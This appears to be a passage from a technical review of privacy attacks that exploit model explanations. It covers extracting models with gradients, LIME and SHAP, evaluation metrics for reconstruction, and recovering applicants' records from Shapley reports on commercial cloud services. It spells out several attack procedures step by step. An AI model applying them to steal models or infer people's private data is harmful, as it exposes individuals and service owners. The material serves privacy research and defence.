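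Commercial services usually process gradients before showing them to users. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at several noisy copies of the input, which makes the explanation less erratic. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight line from a blank image to the input, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's value. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) tested the attack on both methods in a follow-up also called *MEGEX*.

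On CIFAR-10, raw gradients worked as well as full access to the target's parameters. With SmoothGrad, the substitute reached about 60% accuracy when the service averaged 25 noisy copies, and about 40% when it averaged one or ten. Integrated Gradients also gave about 40%. The SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients results were all below the 81% that the review reports for an attack without explanations at the same budget. On pictures of clothing, SmoothGrad worked about as well as raw gradients, while Integrated Gradients still failed. Miura and colleagues conclude that harder datasets require more exact gradients.

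Miura and colleagues' attack on Integrated Gradients tries to undo the processing that the method applies to gradients. The attacker requests explanations for an image and for a slightly scaled-up version, subtracts one from the other, and divides by the amount of scaling. The attack failed, which they attribute to the depth of the networks. The regions in which a deep network is linear are so small that even slight scaling can move an image out of them.

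The formula itself may also be wrong. In the loan model, the applicant with income 0.25 and savings 0.5 has Integrated Gradients of 0.2 and 0.3. Scaling the input up by 10% gives 0.22 and 0.33, and the calculation returns 0.2 and 0.3 again. The attacker still has to divide these by the input values, 0.25 and 0.5, to get the weights 0.8 and 0.6, but the published formula and algorithm both omit this step.

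The service also approximates the line with a fixed number of points, 50 in this test. Miura and colleagues scaled the image by one part in 100 million, which rarely moves any of the 50 points into a different linear region. The subtraction then recovers the average slope along the line instead of the slope at the image. Their result is weak evidence that Integrated Gradients protects a model, because a better method might recover the slope at the image.

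Milli and colleagues found almost no difference between raw gradients and SmoothGrad. They used the gradients as training targets on real images, where a good average slope is still informative. A generator needs the slope at one exact point to find inputs on which the models disagree. This probably explains the different results, so a test of processed gradients against one attack is weak evidence about the other.

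### Choosing the next query

LIME and SHAP also work for models that have no gradients, such as decision trees. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, use them to decide where to query. The attacker knows the type of model and starts with one or a few real records of each class. She then proceeds as follows:

1. Send a record and receive its label and explanation.
2. Pick the few features that the explanation ranks highest, usually three.
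3. Create new records by changing those features, and put them on a list of records to send.
4. Continue until the budget runs out, with a cap on the number of records per class, and train a substitute on all the answers.

With SHAP, the attacker has to choose how far to move each feature. LIME helps more because, by default, it sorts the values of each continuous feature into bins. For a record with a humidity of 91.71, the explanation might show that humidity above 88.5 supported the prediction, so the attacker tries 88.49.

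The attack did well on simple models. For a logistic regression that classifies breast tumours from 30 features, substitutes reached 99.2% agreement after 100 queries, using SHAP and ten starting records. The test set had about 85 records, so the substitutes disagreed with the model on fewer than one record on average. But substitutes trained on the starting records without any queries were already fairly good on this dataset. According to the 2026 review, no comparable query count exists for the older attack that solves equations. In principle, an attacker who sees exact scores needs only 31 queries, because the model has 31 unknown numbers and each score gives one equation.

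Complex trees were harder to copy. On Adult Income, where the tree was more than 20 levels deep, the best substitutes reached 93.7% agreement after 1,000 queries and some tuning of the step sizes. The attack can miss branches that neither the starting records nor the explanations lead to. It was useless on images because the pixels all had similar importance, so ranking them did not guide the attacker.

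The number of features the attacker changes also matters. Against a logistic regression on Adult Income, with LIME explanations, substitutes never exceeded 77% agreement when the attacker changed only the top feature, which may be no better than predicting the same class for everyone. Agreement reached 95% when the attacker changed the top five.

### Separating the explanation from the query strategy

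AUTOLYCUS combines a ranking of features, LIME's bin edges and a search procedure, so its results do not show which of the three helps. Magara and colleagues tested these components separately. They trained logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest-neighbour, decision tree and random forest targets on each of six tabular datasets: Adult Income, breast tumours, crops, handwritten digits recorded as pen positions, nursery applications and mushrooms. The attacker had 100 queries for the breast tumours and 1,000 for every other dataset. For the main comparisons, Magara and colleagues retrained each target on ten random splits of the data and averaged the results.

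Magara and colleagues compared the ranked features with randomly chosen ones, keeping everything else the same. Averaged over the 30 combinations of dataset and model, SHAP's ranking changed agreement by −0.16 points relative to random features, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35, and LIME's changed it by −0.64 points. The effect varied widely between combinations. On the mushroom data, SHAP's ranking raised agreement by 9.8 points for a decision tree but lowered it by 11.2 points for a logistic regression. They found no rule that predicts which targets benefit.

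Stepping just past the edge of each feature's bin raised agreement by 6.7 points on average, and by as much as 41 points on the crop data, compared with moving each feature by one unit from its current value. This control is weak, however, because one unit is a tiny step for a feature such as humidity, so the attacker without bin edges barely explores the input space.

LIME's default bin edges are the quartiles of a background dataset, so they contain no information about the model. An attacker with some data of her own can calculate similar edges, and Magara and colleagues tested whether these work as well as the service's. In the 12 combinations where bin edges had clearly helped, the service's edges were 0.7 points worse on average than the attacker's own, with an interval from −1.5 to almost zero.

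The attacker needed very little data. With one record for each of the 17 crops, her edges added 40.7 points for logistic regression, compared with 40.9 for the service's edges. Her edges worked less well when she lacked data on most classes. With records for only 6 of the 17 crops or 4 of the 10 digits, they were 5.4 points worse than the service's on average, but they still added about 20 points over using no edges.

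Magara and colleagues then built CUTPURSE, an attack that makes no explanation requests. It uses the attacker's own bin edges and changes randomly chosen features. It generates varied inputs by recombining the starting records and searches for boundary crossings by repeated halving. The table gives average agreement over all 30 combinations.

| Attack | Feature ranking | Bin edges | Agreement (%) |
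|---|---|---|---|
| Basic search | random | none | 68.8 |
| AUTOLYCUS without edges | from the service | none | 69.6 |
| AUTOLYCUS | from the service | from the service | 76.3 |
| Basic search with own edges | random | attacker's own | 76.8 |
| CUTPURSE | random | attacker's own | 80.1 |

CUTPURSE's lead comes from datasets with continuous features, where it beat AUTOLYCUS by 6.9 points on average. It trailed by 2.5 points on the nursery and mushroom data, which have only categorical features, because bin edges mean little for arbitrarily numbered categories. It can also trail with only 100 queries, because it uses up to 55 of them to generate varied inputs and search for boundaries.

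All the attackers in this comparison had data from the right domain, received class probabilities, and trained a substitute of the same type as the target. The results cover LIME and SHAP with default settings on small tabular models, and Magara and colleagues do not extend them to neural networks or other explanation methods.

### What determines the explanation gain

The measured benefit of explanations in AUTOLYCUS depends on the baseline. AUTOLYCUS scores 7.5 points higher than the basic search but 0.5 points lower than an attacker who calculates her own bin edges. Both attackers without explanations have the same data, but only the second uses it well. A matched comparison therefore has to let the attacker without explanations make the best available use of what she already knows.

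Gradients depend on the model itself, so an attacker cannot calculate them from her own data. She can estimate one from scores by changing each feature slightly and recording the difference. This takes one query for the original input and one per feature, which comes to eight for the crop data, with seven features, and 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values. A raw gradient therefore saves far more queries on images than on a short application form. The measured savings on CIFAR-10 are smaller, about 8-fold for MEGEX and 10- to 100-fold for Milli and colleagues, because attackers without explanations can manage with rougher information.

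A dataset can also be too easy to show any gain. The 2026 review lists SVHN among the datasets on which processed gradients help the MEGEX attack. But in the 2022 tests, every version of the attack did about equally well on SVHN, including one that queried the target model with random images from an untrained generator.

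## Measuring the error of a reconstructed record

An attacker can use an explanation to guess a person's record. Suppose an applicant's true record has income 0.20, savings 0.70 and a 1 for owning a home, and the attacker guesses 0.22, 0.40 and 1. The guess is close on income, far off on savings and exact on home ownership, and the usual measures give it very different scores.

### Three measures for a table row

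The mean absolute error is the average distance between the guess and the truth over the n features:

error = (1/n) × Σ |guessᵢ − truthᵢ|

For the applicant, the average error is (0.02 + 0.30 + 0) / 3, or 0.107. Luo and colleagues use this measure for their attack on Shapley values, after rescaling every feature to between 0 and 1.

The success rate is the share of features for which the guess falls within a chosen tolerance of the true value. At a tolerance of 0.1, the attacker recovers two of the three features, income and home ownership. At 0.01 she recovers only home ownership, and at 0.35 she recovers all three.

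For categorical features such as occupation, accuracy should be measured by the exact-match rate, the share of those features that the attacker gets exactly right. Here it is one out of one. A mean error over categories depends on the numbers assigned to them. If five marital statuses are numbered alphabetically at equal intervals from 0 (divorced) to 1 (widowed), mistaking a divorced person for a married one gives an error of 0.25, and mistaking them for a widowed one gives an error of 1. Luo and colleagues' errors on the Adult Income census data probably include distances of this kind, because eight of the 14 features they list for it are categorical.

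*TabLeak* (2022) attacks federated learning, in which several parties train a model together and share gradients instead of data. It uses a single score for a reconstructed record, counting a categorical feature as correct if it matches exactly and a numerical feature as correct if it falls within a tolerance of the true value.

Luo and colleagues use "success rate" differently, to mean the share of features that get an answer, whether right or wrong. One of their attacks gives no answer for a feature when the candidate values spread too widely. If that attack gave no answer for the applicant's savings, its success rate would be 67% and its mean error on the other two features would be 0.01. Its mean error is therefore not comparable with that of an attack that must answer for every feature.

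### Scale and tolerance

Suppose the bank's savings scale ends at £50,000, so that the applicant has £35,000 and the guess of £20,000 is £15,000 too low. If the bank adds one customer with £500,000 and rescales, the applicant's true savings become 0.07 on the new scale and the guess becomes 0.04. The mean error falls from 0.107 to 0.017, and the success rate at a tolerance of 0.1 rises to three out of three, even though the guess is still £15,000 too low.

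*TabLeak* sets the tolerance at 0.319 standard deviations of each feature. On Adult Income, that is 4.2 years of age, 3.8 working hours a week and $2,395 of capital gains. A tolerance of one tenth of each feature's range would be much looser, at about 7 years of age and $10,000 of capital gains. Neither rule works well for capital gains, because a guess of zero is right for nearly everyone.

*TabLeak* set its tolerance before running any experiments, which ruled out picking the one that made the attack look best. An evaluator can also report the success rate at several tolerances, each stated in units such as pounds or years.

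### What a guess scores without an attack

The table gives scores for some simple guesses at the income of applicants spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The last row uses the loan model that approves applicants when 0.8 × income + 0.6 × savings is at least 0.7.

| Guess | Expected error | Within 0.1 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| a uniform random number | 0.33 | 19% |
| a random number from a bell curve around 0.5 (standard deviation 0.25) | 0.31 | 19% |
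| always 0.5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.26, knowing only that the bank refused | 0.17 | 33% |

Luo and colleagues use the first two as baselines for an attacker with no background data. Both average 0.5, so always answering 0.5 has a smaller expected error than either, whatever the true value is.

The last row is a prediction-only baseline, in which the attacker guesses the median income of the applicants this model refuses. An attack on the explanation shows an explanation gain only if it does better than this baseline's 0.17.

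Real features are seldom uniformly distributed. If five customers have savings of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80, always guessing their mean, 0.20, gives an average absolute error of 0.24, while always guessing their median, 0.05, gives 0.17. The best constant guess is the median for absolute error, the mean for squared error, and the most common value for exact matches.

Luo and colleagues' baseline for an attacker who has similar data is a record drawn at random from the same distribution. On Adult Income, its error is 0.193, against 0.077 for their attack. They do not report the error of guessing the median, but a random draw's expected error is between one and two times the median's, so the median's error would be between 0.097 and 0.193. The attack's error is lower than that too, but the difference could be as small as 0.02.

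The right baseline also depends on the data under attack. *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) reports match rates, the share of reconstructed rows that occur in the private data. How worrying a given match rate is depends on how varied the population is and how many people the dataset covers, so the paper compares each rate with that of an informed guesser who has statistics about similar datasets but no access to the one under attack.

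### A single hidden attribute

Some attacks infer only one attribute, such as race or sex, and are scored by how often they get it right. Suppose 85 of 100 people belong to a majority group. An attack that correctly classifies 83 of them and 4 of the other 15 is 87% accurate, but guessing "majority" for everyone is 85% accurate. The attack gains only 2 of the 15 percentage points between that baseline and a perfect score, or 13%.

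*SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) uses a score that gives more weight to rare values. A correct guess scores n/count points, where n is the number of people and count is the number who share the true value. Here, a correct guess scores 1.18 points for a majority member and 6.67 for a minority member. The attack scores 124 of 200 possible points, or 62%, while answering "majority" for everyone scores 50%. This score is the counterpart of class-balanced agreement. With C possible values, guessing the same value for everyone always scores 1/C of the possible points.

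The attacker may also know features that reveal the attribute. For example, the Adult Income data have a field with values such as "husband" and "wife", which indicates the sex of most married people. Oksuz and colleagues therefore ask for a baseline that uses such proxies as well as one that uses the class prior.

A guess about a training record can be right because the synthetic data exposes that record or because the person is typical. To separate the two causes, Golob and colleagues run the same attack on people who were not in the training data. The attacker sees a synthetic dataset, knows some facts about a person, and guesses the rest. Guesses of income class from Synthpop's data scored 73.7 for people in the training data and 72.1 for outsiders. With TabDDPM, the scores were 86.4 and 72.9. TabDDPM had therefore exposed something about the people in its training data, while Synthpop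 had mostly reproduced general patterns. The scores for outsiders still matter, because a correct inference can harm someone who was never in the data.

### Images

For images, researchers usually start with the mean squared error over pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

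in decibels, and higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the two images' brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, then averages over the windows. For one window it is

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + 0.0001)(2σₓᵧ + 0.0009)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + 0.0001)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + 0.0009)]

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance and σₓᵧ the covariance of the two images. Identical windows score 1.

Suppose a striped image has four pixels with values 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6. One reconstruction is too bright by 0.1 in every pixel, and another is plain grey, with every pixel at 0.5. Every pixel is off by 0.1 in both, so both have a mean squared error of 0.01 and a PSNR of 20 decibels. But the SSIM is 0.98 for the bright reconstruction and 0.08 for the grey one, which has lost the stripes.

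SSIM can still be high when an attack fails to recover the sensitive part of a picture. If an attack reproduces the plain background that fills 80% of a portrait and returns grey for the face, the SSIM averaged over windows is about 0.82. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting image similarity together with a test of whether the attack recovered the private fact, such as whether someone can identify the person.

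Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, compared the usual measures with human judgement. They attacked 14 image classifiers and asked five annotators per image whether they could recognise what the reconstruction showed. They ranked the classifiers by how often people recognised the images and compared this ranking with the one each measure gave. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.29 for SSIM. This means that the SSIM and human rankings agreed on which of two classifiers leaked more in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The best existing measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall distribution of two sets of images using features from a neural network. Its correlation was 0.56.

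Two other measures followed human judgement more closely. Sun and colleagues trained a network called SemSim on the annotators' answers. Its correlation with human judgement was also higher on datasets and attacks it had not seen, but it needs human labels for training. Their other measure was how well an ordinary classifier recognised the reconstructions. This measure's correlation with the human ranking was 0.70 with a classifier that had 82% accuracy on normal images and 0.50 with one that had 65% accuracy, so it depends on having a good classifier.

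Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used the multimodal model GPT-4o to judge reconstructions from face classifiers trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 photographs. They asked it which of six reconstructions looked most like the original. For an attack called PLGMI, it chose the one from the smallest training set 28% of the time and the one from the largest 8% of the time. Squared error instead suggested that reconstructions improved with more training data, falling from 0.122 to 0.074 as the training set grew. Two other models, InternVL 2.5 and Claude 3.7, also favoured the smallest training set when judging a variant of the attack. These results show some agreement among models, but human ratings would be needed to show whether people agree with them.

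### Matching rows when the order is lost

An explanation report belongs to one person, so an evaluator knows which true record to compare with the guess, but an attack that rebuilds a whole training set returns rows in no particular order. Suppose two customers have incomes of 0.2 and 0.9 and the attack returns 0.8 and 0.3. In that order, each guess is wrong by 0.6, but if the evaluator swaps them, each is wrong by only 0.1.

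The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance without trying every possibility. *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) solves this pairing problem using the Manhattan distance between rows, then reports the share of yes-or-no attributes that differ. *Probabilistic Dataset Reconstruction from Interpretable Models* (2023) aligns rows in the same way before calculating how much uncertainty remains.

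Matching uses the true data, which the attacker does not have, and it improves the score of any guess. For one uniform feature and one record, a random guess has an expected error of 0.33. With the best pairing, this falls to 0.27 for two records and to about 0.04 for 100 records, although the guesses are still random. The effect is weaker with many features, because a guess then has to be close to the true record on all of them.

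*TabLeak* shows the effect on Adult Income. Random guesses drawn from the true frequency of each value were 53.9% accurate for batches of 8 records and 61.2% for batches of 128. An older attack was 59.5% accurate on the larger batches, no better than guessing. *TabLeak*'s own attack was 95.2% accurate on the small batches and 71.4% on the large ones, so its lead over guessing shrank from 41 points to 10.

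A baseline therefore has to go through the same matching. Ferry and colleagues do this and average over 100 random guesses. Their guesses use the values each attribute can take but not how common those values are, so their baseline is easier to beat than the one in *TabLeak*.

An attacker who does not know how many rows the training set had may return too many or too few. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) adapts its measure for this case and averages the distance over matched pairs. Any such average should be reported with the number of missing and surplus rows, because an attack that returned only ten of 100 rows, all perfectly reconstructed, would have an average error of zero.

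Wen and colleagues instead compare each reconstructed image with the nearest true one, and report coverage, the share of true images that are nearest to at least one reconstruction. They require the reconstructed set to be the same size as the true one, and forbid using the true data to choose the best candidates. With the DeepDream attack, the squared error fell from 0.128 to 0.041 as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 faces, while coverage fell from 100% to 8%. Part of the drop in error may be chance, because a larger set is more likely to contain a face close to any given picture.

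### What an average leaves out

The average error over all features can hide how accurately an attack recovers a sensitive one. If an attack recovers a person's HIV status exactly but does no better than guessing 0.5 on 19 other, uniformly distributed features, its mean error is 0.24, almost the same as the baseline's 0.25. In Luo and colleagues' test on credit card customers, the errors for the first 12 features averaged 0.115 but ranged from 0.052 to 0.281. An evaluator should report the success rate for each sensitive feature separately.

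An average over people has the same problem. If an attack recovers 10 of 1,000 people exactly and guesses 0.5 for the rest, the mean error falls only from 0.25 to 0.2475. Golob and colleagues found that attacks on TabDDPM's synthetic data did 3.4 times as well on the 10% of people whose known features were most unusual as on everyone else. The attacks did seven times as well on American Indian and Alaska Native people, who made up 1.1% of the data, as on white people. When the data holder instead suppressed rare combinations of values in the real records, attacks scored 4.1 on American Indian and Alaska Native people and 29.8 on white people, so the majority was more exposed.

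Whether the attacker can tell which guesses are right also matters. Almost any row of a table looks plausible, so she cannot judge a reconstructed row by eye as she could a photograph. *TabLeak* repeats the attack from different random starting points and treats agreement between runs as a sign that a value is right. In batches of 128 records, it got 71.4% of all features right, and more than 93% right in the quarter it selected by this agreement. The census study also ranks its reconstructed rows by confidence and reports the match rate at each cut-off.

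## Reconstructing a person's data from an attribution report

As the loan example showed, when a model is linear and its features are independent, dividing the Shapley value for income by income's weight and adding the average income gives the applicant's income. The same method works for savings, which have a weight of 0.6 and an average of 0.40. If a report gives a refused applicant a Shapley value of −0.12 for savings, the applicant's savings are 0.40 − 0.12/0.6 = 0.20.

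Anyone who can query the service can find the weight and the average with two invented applicants. One with no savings gets a Shapley value of −0.24, and one with savings of 1 gets +0.36. The difference, 0.60, is the weight. The Shapley value is zero at savings of 0.24/0.60 = 0.40, which is the average. If the two applicants differ in every feature, these two queries give the weight and average of every feature.

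Suppose the bank also asks for the applicant's age, but the model gives age a weight of zero. The Shapley value for age is then zero for everybody, so the report reveals nothing about the applicant's age.

The loan model's gradient, by contrast, is the same for every applicant, so it reveals the model's weights but nothing about the applicant. A Shapley value reveals the applicant's data because it includes the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Integrated Gradients also includes a difference, measured from a blank or other baseline input, so for a linear model the same calculation recovers the applicant's data.

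### When features interact

Most models are not linear, so a feature's Shapley value depends on the other features too. For example, a model's score might be income × savings, and a service might compare each applicant with one reference person whose income and savings are both 0.5. For an applicant with income 0.3 and savings 0.9, revealing income first changes the score by −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.10. Revealing it after savings changes the score by −0.2 × 0.9 = −0.18. Income's Shapley value is the average, −0.14.

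An applicant with income 0.22 and savings 0.5 also gets −0.14 for income. An attacker who looks only at that number cannot tell the two incomes apart, but one who uses the whole report can, because the Shapley values for savings differ (+0.16 and 0).

### Two attacks on Shapley reports

Luo and colleagues designed one attack that uses the whole report and one that takes each feature separately.

The first attacker has records from the same population as the victim, as a rival bank might. She sends them to the service and receives their Shapley values. She then trains a small neural network to predict a record from its Shapley values and feeds it the values from the victim's report. She does not need to know the type of model, its weights or the reference record.

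The victim's report must come from the same model and use the same reference as the attacker's queries. If the bank had raised its reference savings from 0.4 to 0.5 in the meantime, a value of −0.12 would mean savings of 0.30, but the attacker would still infer 0.20.

The second attacker has no data. She invents applicants by drawing each feature at random, sends them to the service, and then handles one feature at a time:

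1. Find the invented applicants whose Shapley value for this feature is close to the victim's. The default tolerance is a fifth of the range of the Shapley values she has seen, and she keeps at least 30 applicants.
2. If the kept applicants' values for the feature spread over more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, give no answer.
3. Otherwise, answer with their average.

For savings in the loan model, the Shapley values range from −0.24 to +0.36, so a fifth of the range is 0.12. For the victim whose value is −0.12, the attacker keeps invented applicants with savings between 0 and 0.40, which average about 0.20. The method is less accurate at the ends of the scale. For a victim with no savings, she keeps applicants with savings between 0 and 0.20 and estimates 0.10 instead of 0. Age has no weight in the model, so every invented applicant matches equally well. The 30 she keeps have ages from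 nearly the whole range, so she gives no estimate.

This method assumes that the model is roughly a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Luo and colleagues derive a bound on the method's error, but the bound is loose. If 30 kept values lie within 0.1 of each other, the estimate is within 0.2 of the true value with a probability of about 75%. If they span 0.5, the estimate is within 0.6 with a probability of 61%. The second bound is useless, because always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5.

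They also estimate how much a Shapley value reveals about its feature:

information = ½ log₂(variance of the Shapley values / variance of the noise)

The noise arises because the service usually samples some of the possible orders of features instead of trying them all. The result is in bits, and each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If the Shapley values vary 16 times as much as the noise, the formula gives 2 bits, enough to place a feature in the right quarter of its range. Luo and colleagues conclude that any meaningful report leaks some information, because explanations are useful only if the noise stays below the signal.

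The formula assumes bell-shaped distributions and attributes all variation that is not noise to the feature. In the income × savings model, some of the variation in income's Shapley value comes from savings, so the formula overstates how much that value reveals about income.

The published paper also contained a theorem to motivate the first attack. Luo and colleagues later found an error in its proof and replaced the theorem with the observation that no two records in their experiments had the same Shapley values. The attacks and their results did not change.

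### Tests on Google, Microsoft and IBM services

Luo and colleagues tested the attacks on six public datasets, including census, bank marketing, credit card and hospital records, with 14 to 170 features each. For each dataset they trained a neural network, a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest and a set of gradient-boosted trees. They deployed these models on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and ran IBM's explanation package on their own computer. They trained each model on 60% of the records, gave the first attacker access to another 20%, and attacked the remaining 20%.

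According to the paper's summary, the first attacker could use 100 queries to reconstruct records with an average error of about 0.10. The second attacker gave estimates for at least 30% of the features, with an average error of about 0.14.

More queries helped the first attacker only a little. When Luo and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 1,600 for the neural network on credit card data, the error fell by 0.03 for the first attacker and 0.05 for the second. With more queries, the second attacker also answered many more features, though not necessarily correctly. The table gives the percentage she answered with 100 and with 1,600 queries, mostly on Google's service.

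| Dataset | Neural network | SVM | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card customers | 59 → 80 | 56 → 96 | 45 → 59 | 47 → 75 |
| Hospital patients with diabetes | 39 → 83 | 38 → 70 | 28 → 45 | 32 → 54 |
| Truck failures | 78 → 100 | 90 → 96 | 31 → 49 | 29 → 38 |
| Insurance customers | 95 → 97 | 61 → 75 | 32 → 45 | 30 → 34 |

The smallest figure in the table is 28%, slightly below the 30% in the summary.

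Both attacks did worse on the two tree-based models. Luo and colleagues rank the models from most to least vulnerable as neural network, SVM, random forest and boosted trees, though the table has exceptions. They explain that the small attack network cannot easily approximate the complicated boundaries of a hundred trees, and that neural networks behave almost linearly for important features. A simpler reason is that a tree treats all savings amounts between two of its thresholds alike, so an attack on its Shapley values can at best find the right interval, unless other features help narrow it down.

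The evidence on average error is less detailed. With a neural network on Google's service, the first attacker's error was 0.064 on the bank marketing data. Two experiments on Adult Income gave errors of 0.077 and 0.091, so a difference of 0.01 between two attacks may mean little.

The three companies' services leaked to different degrees. With 1,000 queries against the neural network on the bank marketing data, the second attacker answered 88% of features with IBM's explanations, 93% with Microsoft's and 98% with Google's. For boosted trees, the figures were 34%, 34% and 60%. Google samples up to 50 orders of the features, while the other two use the regression method from SHAP. Luo and colleagues suspect that the regression's errors exceed the attack's tolerance. On the diabetes data with a neural network, however, the attacker answered nearly 100% of features with Microsoft's explanations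 and 83% with Google's.

### Why the attacks recover important features best

If a service rounds its Shapley values to two decimal places, the rounding error can be as large as 0.005. For savings, which has a weight of 0.6, that error changes the reconstructed value by 0.005/0.6, or less than 0.01. For a feature with a weight of 0.05, it changes the value by 0.1. Sampling noise has the same effect, so an attacker can learn less about features that matter less to the model.

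Luo and colleagues tested this on artificial datasets with 12 features, a known number of which determined the label. In the dataset with three important features, the first attacker's error was 0.041 to 0.058 on those three and 0.118 to 0.132 on the nine noise features. If the noise came from a bell curve rescaled to between 0 and 1, a random guess from the same curve would be off by about 0.13, so the attack probably learned nothing about those nine.

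They found a similar pattern on real data. Of the first 12 features of the credit card data, seven had correlations of 0.48 or more with the model's output, and their errors were between 0.052 and 0.077. The other five had correlations below 0.1 and errors between 0.112 and 0.281.

The largest error was on the second feature, which is the customer's sex in the dataset's published column order. The well-recovered features include the credit limit and the history of late payments. These errors are not fully comparable, because a feature with only two possible values varies more than one whose values bunch together, which raises its error. On the diabetes data, error was less closely related to correlation. Two features had the same correlation of 0.36, but their errors were 0.126 and 0.064.

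Attribution reports expose a sensitive feature most when the model relies on it heavily. If a bank's decisions depend heavily on an applicant's debts, those debts are easy to recover from its reports, and these are also the reports that explain its decisions best.

### Exact recovery from linear regression

Toma and Kikuchi prove in their 2024 technical report *AIモデルの説明可能性LIMEとShapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価* that an attacker can recover every feature without error if the target is a linear regression and the Shapley values are exact. Revealing a feature changes a linear model's score by the feature's weight times its difference from the reference, regardless of which features were revealed before it. The Shapley value averages this change over all orders, so it equals the change itself. The record is therefore a linear function of its Shapley values, and an attacker can find that function by linear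 regression if they have at least one more known record than there are features.

That is 15 records for Adult Income, which has 14 features. An attacker who knows that each Shapley value depends on one feature needs only two records, as in the loan example. The proof divides by each feature's weight, so it does not cover features with a weight of zero.

Toma and Kikuchi illustrate the result with ten rows of artificial data with four features. They trained the target on five rows, gave the attacker the same five, and attacked the other five. The table gives the average error over the four features.

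| Target model | Attack model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| linear regression | linear regression | 0.00 |
| linear regression | decision tree | 1.00 |
| decision tree | linear regression | 0.54 |
| decision tree | decision tree | 0.80 |

Guessing the average of the attacker's five rows every time would give an error of 0.76. The decision-tree attack had a higher error on both targets, even though the linear model's reports contained everything needed for a perfect reconstruction. A failed attack may therefore reflect the attacker's choice of method more than the safety of the report.

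They then ran Luo and colleagues' first attack on three of the same datasets (Adult Income, bank marketing and credit card customers), using the same four types of model plus linear regression. Linear regression was the most vulnerable. For every type of model, the reconstructions from Shapley values had a smaller error than a record drawn at random from the attacker's data.

The attack on linear regression was imperfect when the attacker had few records. Toma and Kikuchi attribute this to the service sampling its Shapley values, but their proof suggests another cause, because if every order gives the same change, sampling a few orders gives the exact value. Sampling would matter only if the service also drew new reference records for each request. The attack itself could also be the cause, if it used a neural network like Luo and colleagues' and had too few records to learn a straight line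 well.

Sampling does add noise when the model is not linear. In the income × savings example, a service that tried only one order would report −0.10 or −0.18 instead of −0.14. Luo and colleagues measured the effect with boosted trees by reducing the sampling error from a fifth of the range of the Shapley values to zero. The share of features for which the second attacker gave an answer rose only from 46.9% to 48.2% on the credit card data and from 47.3% to 50.6% on the diabetes data. About 37 random orders are enough to bring the error down to a fifth of the range, so even an approximation that takes little computation protects people very little.

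Toma and Kikuchi compared four optimizers for training the attack network. The two that adjust their step sizes during training (RMSprop and Adam) had smaller errors than the two with fixed step sizes. An evaluator who tries only a fixed-step optimizer will therefore underestimate the leak.

### LIME reports

Luo and colleagues concluded that their attacks are specific to Shapley values. Against a neural network on Adult Income, the first attack had an error of 0.077 with Shapley values and 0.188 with LIME, barely better than the 0.193 from a random draw. With DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activity on an input with its activity on a reference input, the error was 0.153.

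Toma, in *AIモデルの説明可能性 Shapley値からの属性推定リスクの評価とその対策*, a thesis summary, found a much larger leak from LIME. Toma counted a category as recovered if it matched exactly and a number if it fell within a set distance of the truth. Averaged over the four model types, the attack recovered the following shares of features:

| Explanation | 100 known records | 1,600 known records |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 65% | 77% |
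| LIME | 62% | 83% |

With 100 known records and boosted trees on Adult Income, the attack on LIME had a larger error than a random draw.

In a technical report, Toma and Kikuchi instead found Shapley values riskier than LIME regardless of the number of known records. The difference may arise because their average includes linear regression, and an attacker can recover almost everything from Shapley values when the target model is linear. Luo and colleagues' result for LIME comes from one dataset and one model, so it is not good evidence that LIME reports are safe.

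A default LIME report may not require an attack, because it gives the bin that each continuous feature falls into, for example "savings between 0.1 and 0.3". Anyone who reads that label knows the applicant's savings to within 0.2.

Success rates need a baseline here too. Toma and Kikuchi (2024), in *差分プライバシーを保証したモデル説明DPGD-Explainに対するレコード再構築リスクの実験評価*, ran a similar attack on film reviews, each represented by 500 common words marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. The success rate was higher when noise was deliberately added to the explanations. Most of the true values were 0, and Toma and Kikuchi think the attack network had failed to learn and was outputting 0 nearly every time.

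### Reconstructing photographs from saliency maps

For an image classifier, an attribution is usually a saliency map, a grid of numbers showing how much each part of the picture contributed to the prediction. A classifier that tells ten people apart returns ten scores for a photograph, and a 64 by 64 saliency map adds 4,096 numbers arranged like the photograph.

*Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) describes attacks in which the attacker has her own images and access to the classifier. She trains a network to reconstruct an image from its prediction and attribution map, then applies it to somebody else's prediction and map. The simpler designs flatten the map into a list of numbers and build the image from that list. Another design, U-Net, passes the map to the later layers as a grid, which preserves the positions of its values.

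According to Oksuz and colleagues, attacks that used the maps reconstructed images better than attacks that used only the prediction, and the connections in U-Net improved the reconstructions further. The gains appeared in pixel error, structural similarity and tests of whether another model could use the reconstructed image. The risk rose further when the service returned separate maps for several classes, because each map marks different parts of the picture.

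The attack also improved for classifiers that provide no explanations, where the attacker builds a stand-in explanation herself. If she builds it only from the victim's prediction, it cannot contain more information about the photograph than the prediction does. The improvement must then come from making better use of the prediction, so the ordinary prediction-only attack was weaker than it could have been. Better use of the prediction may also explain part of the advantage of real maps over that baseline.

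### Inferring sex or race when the model does not use it

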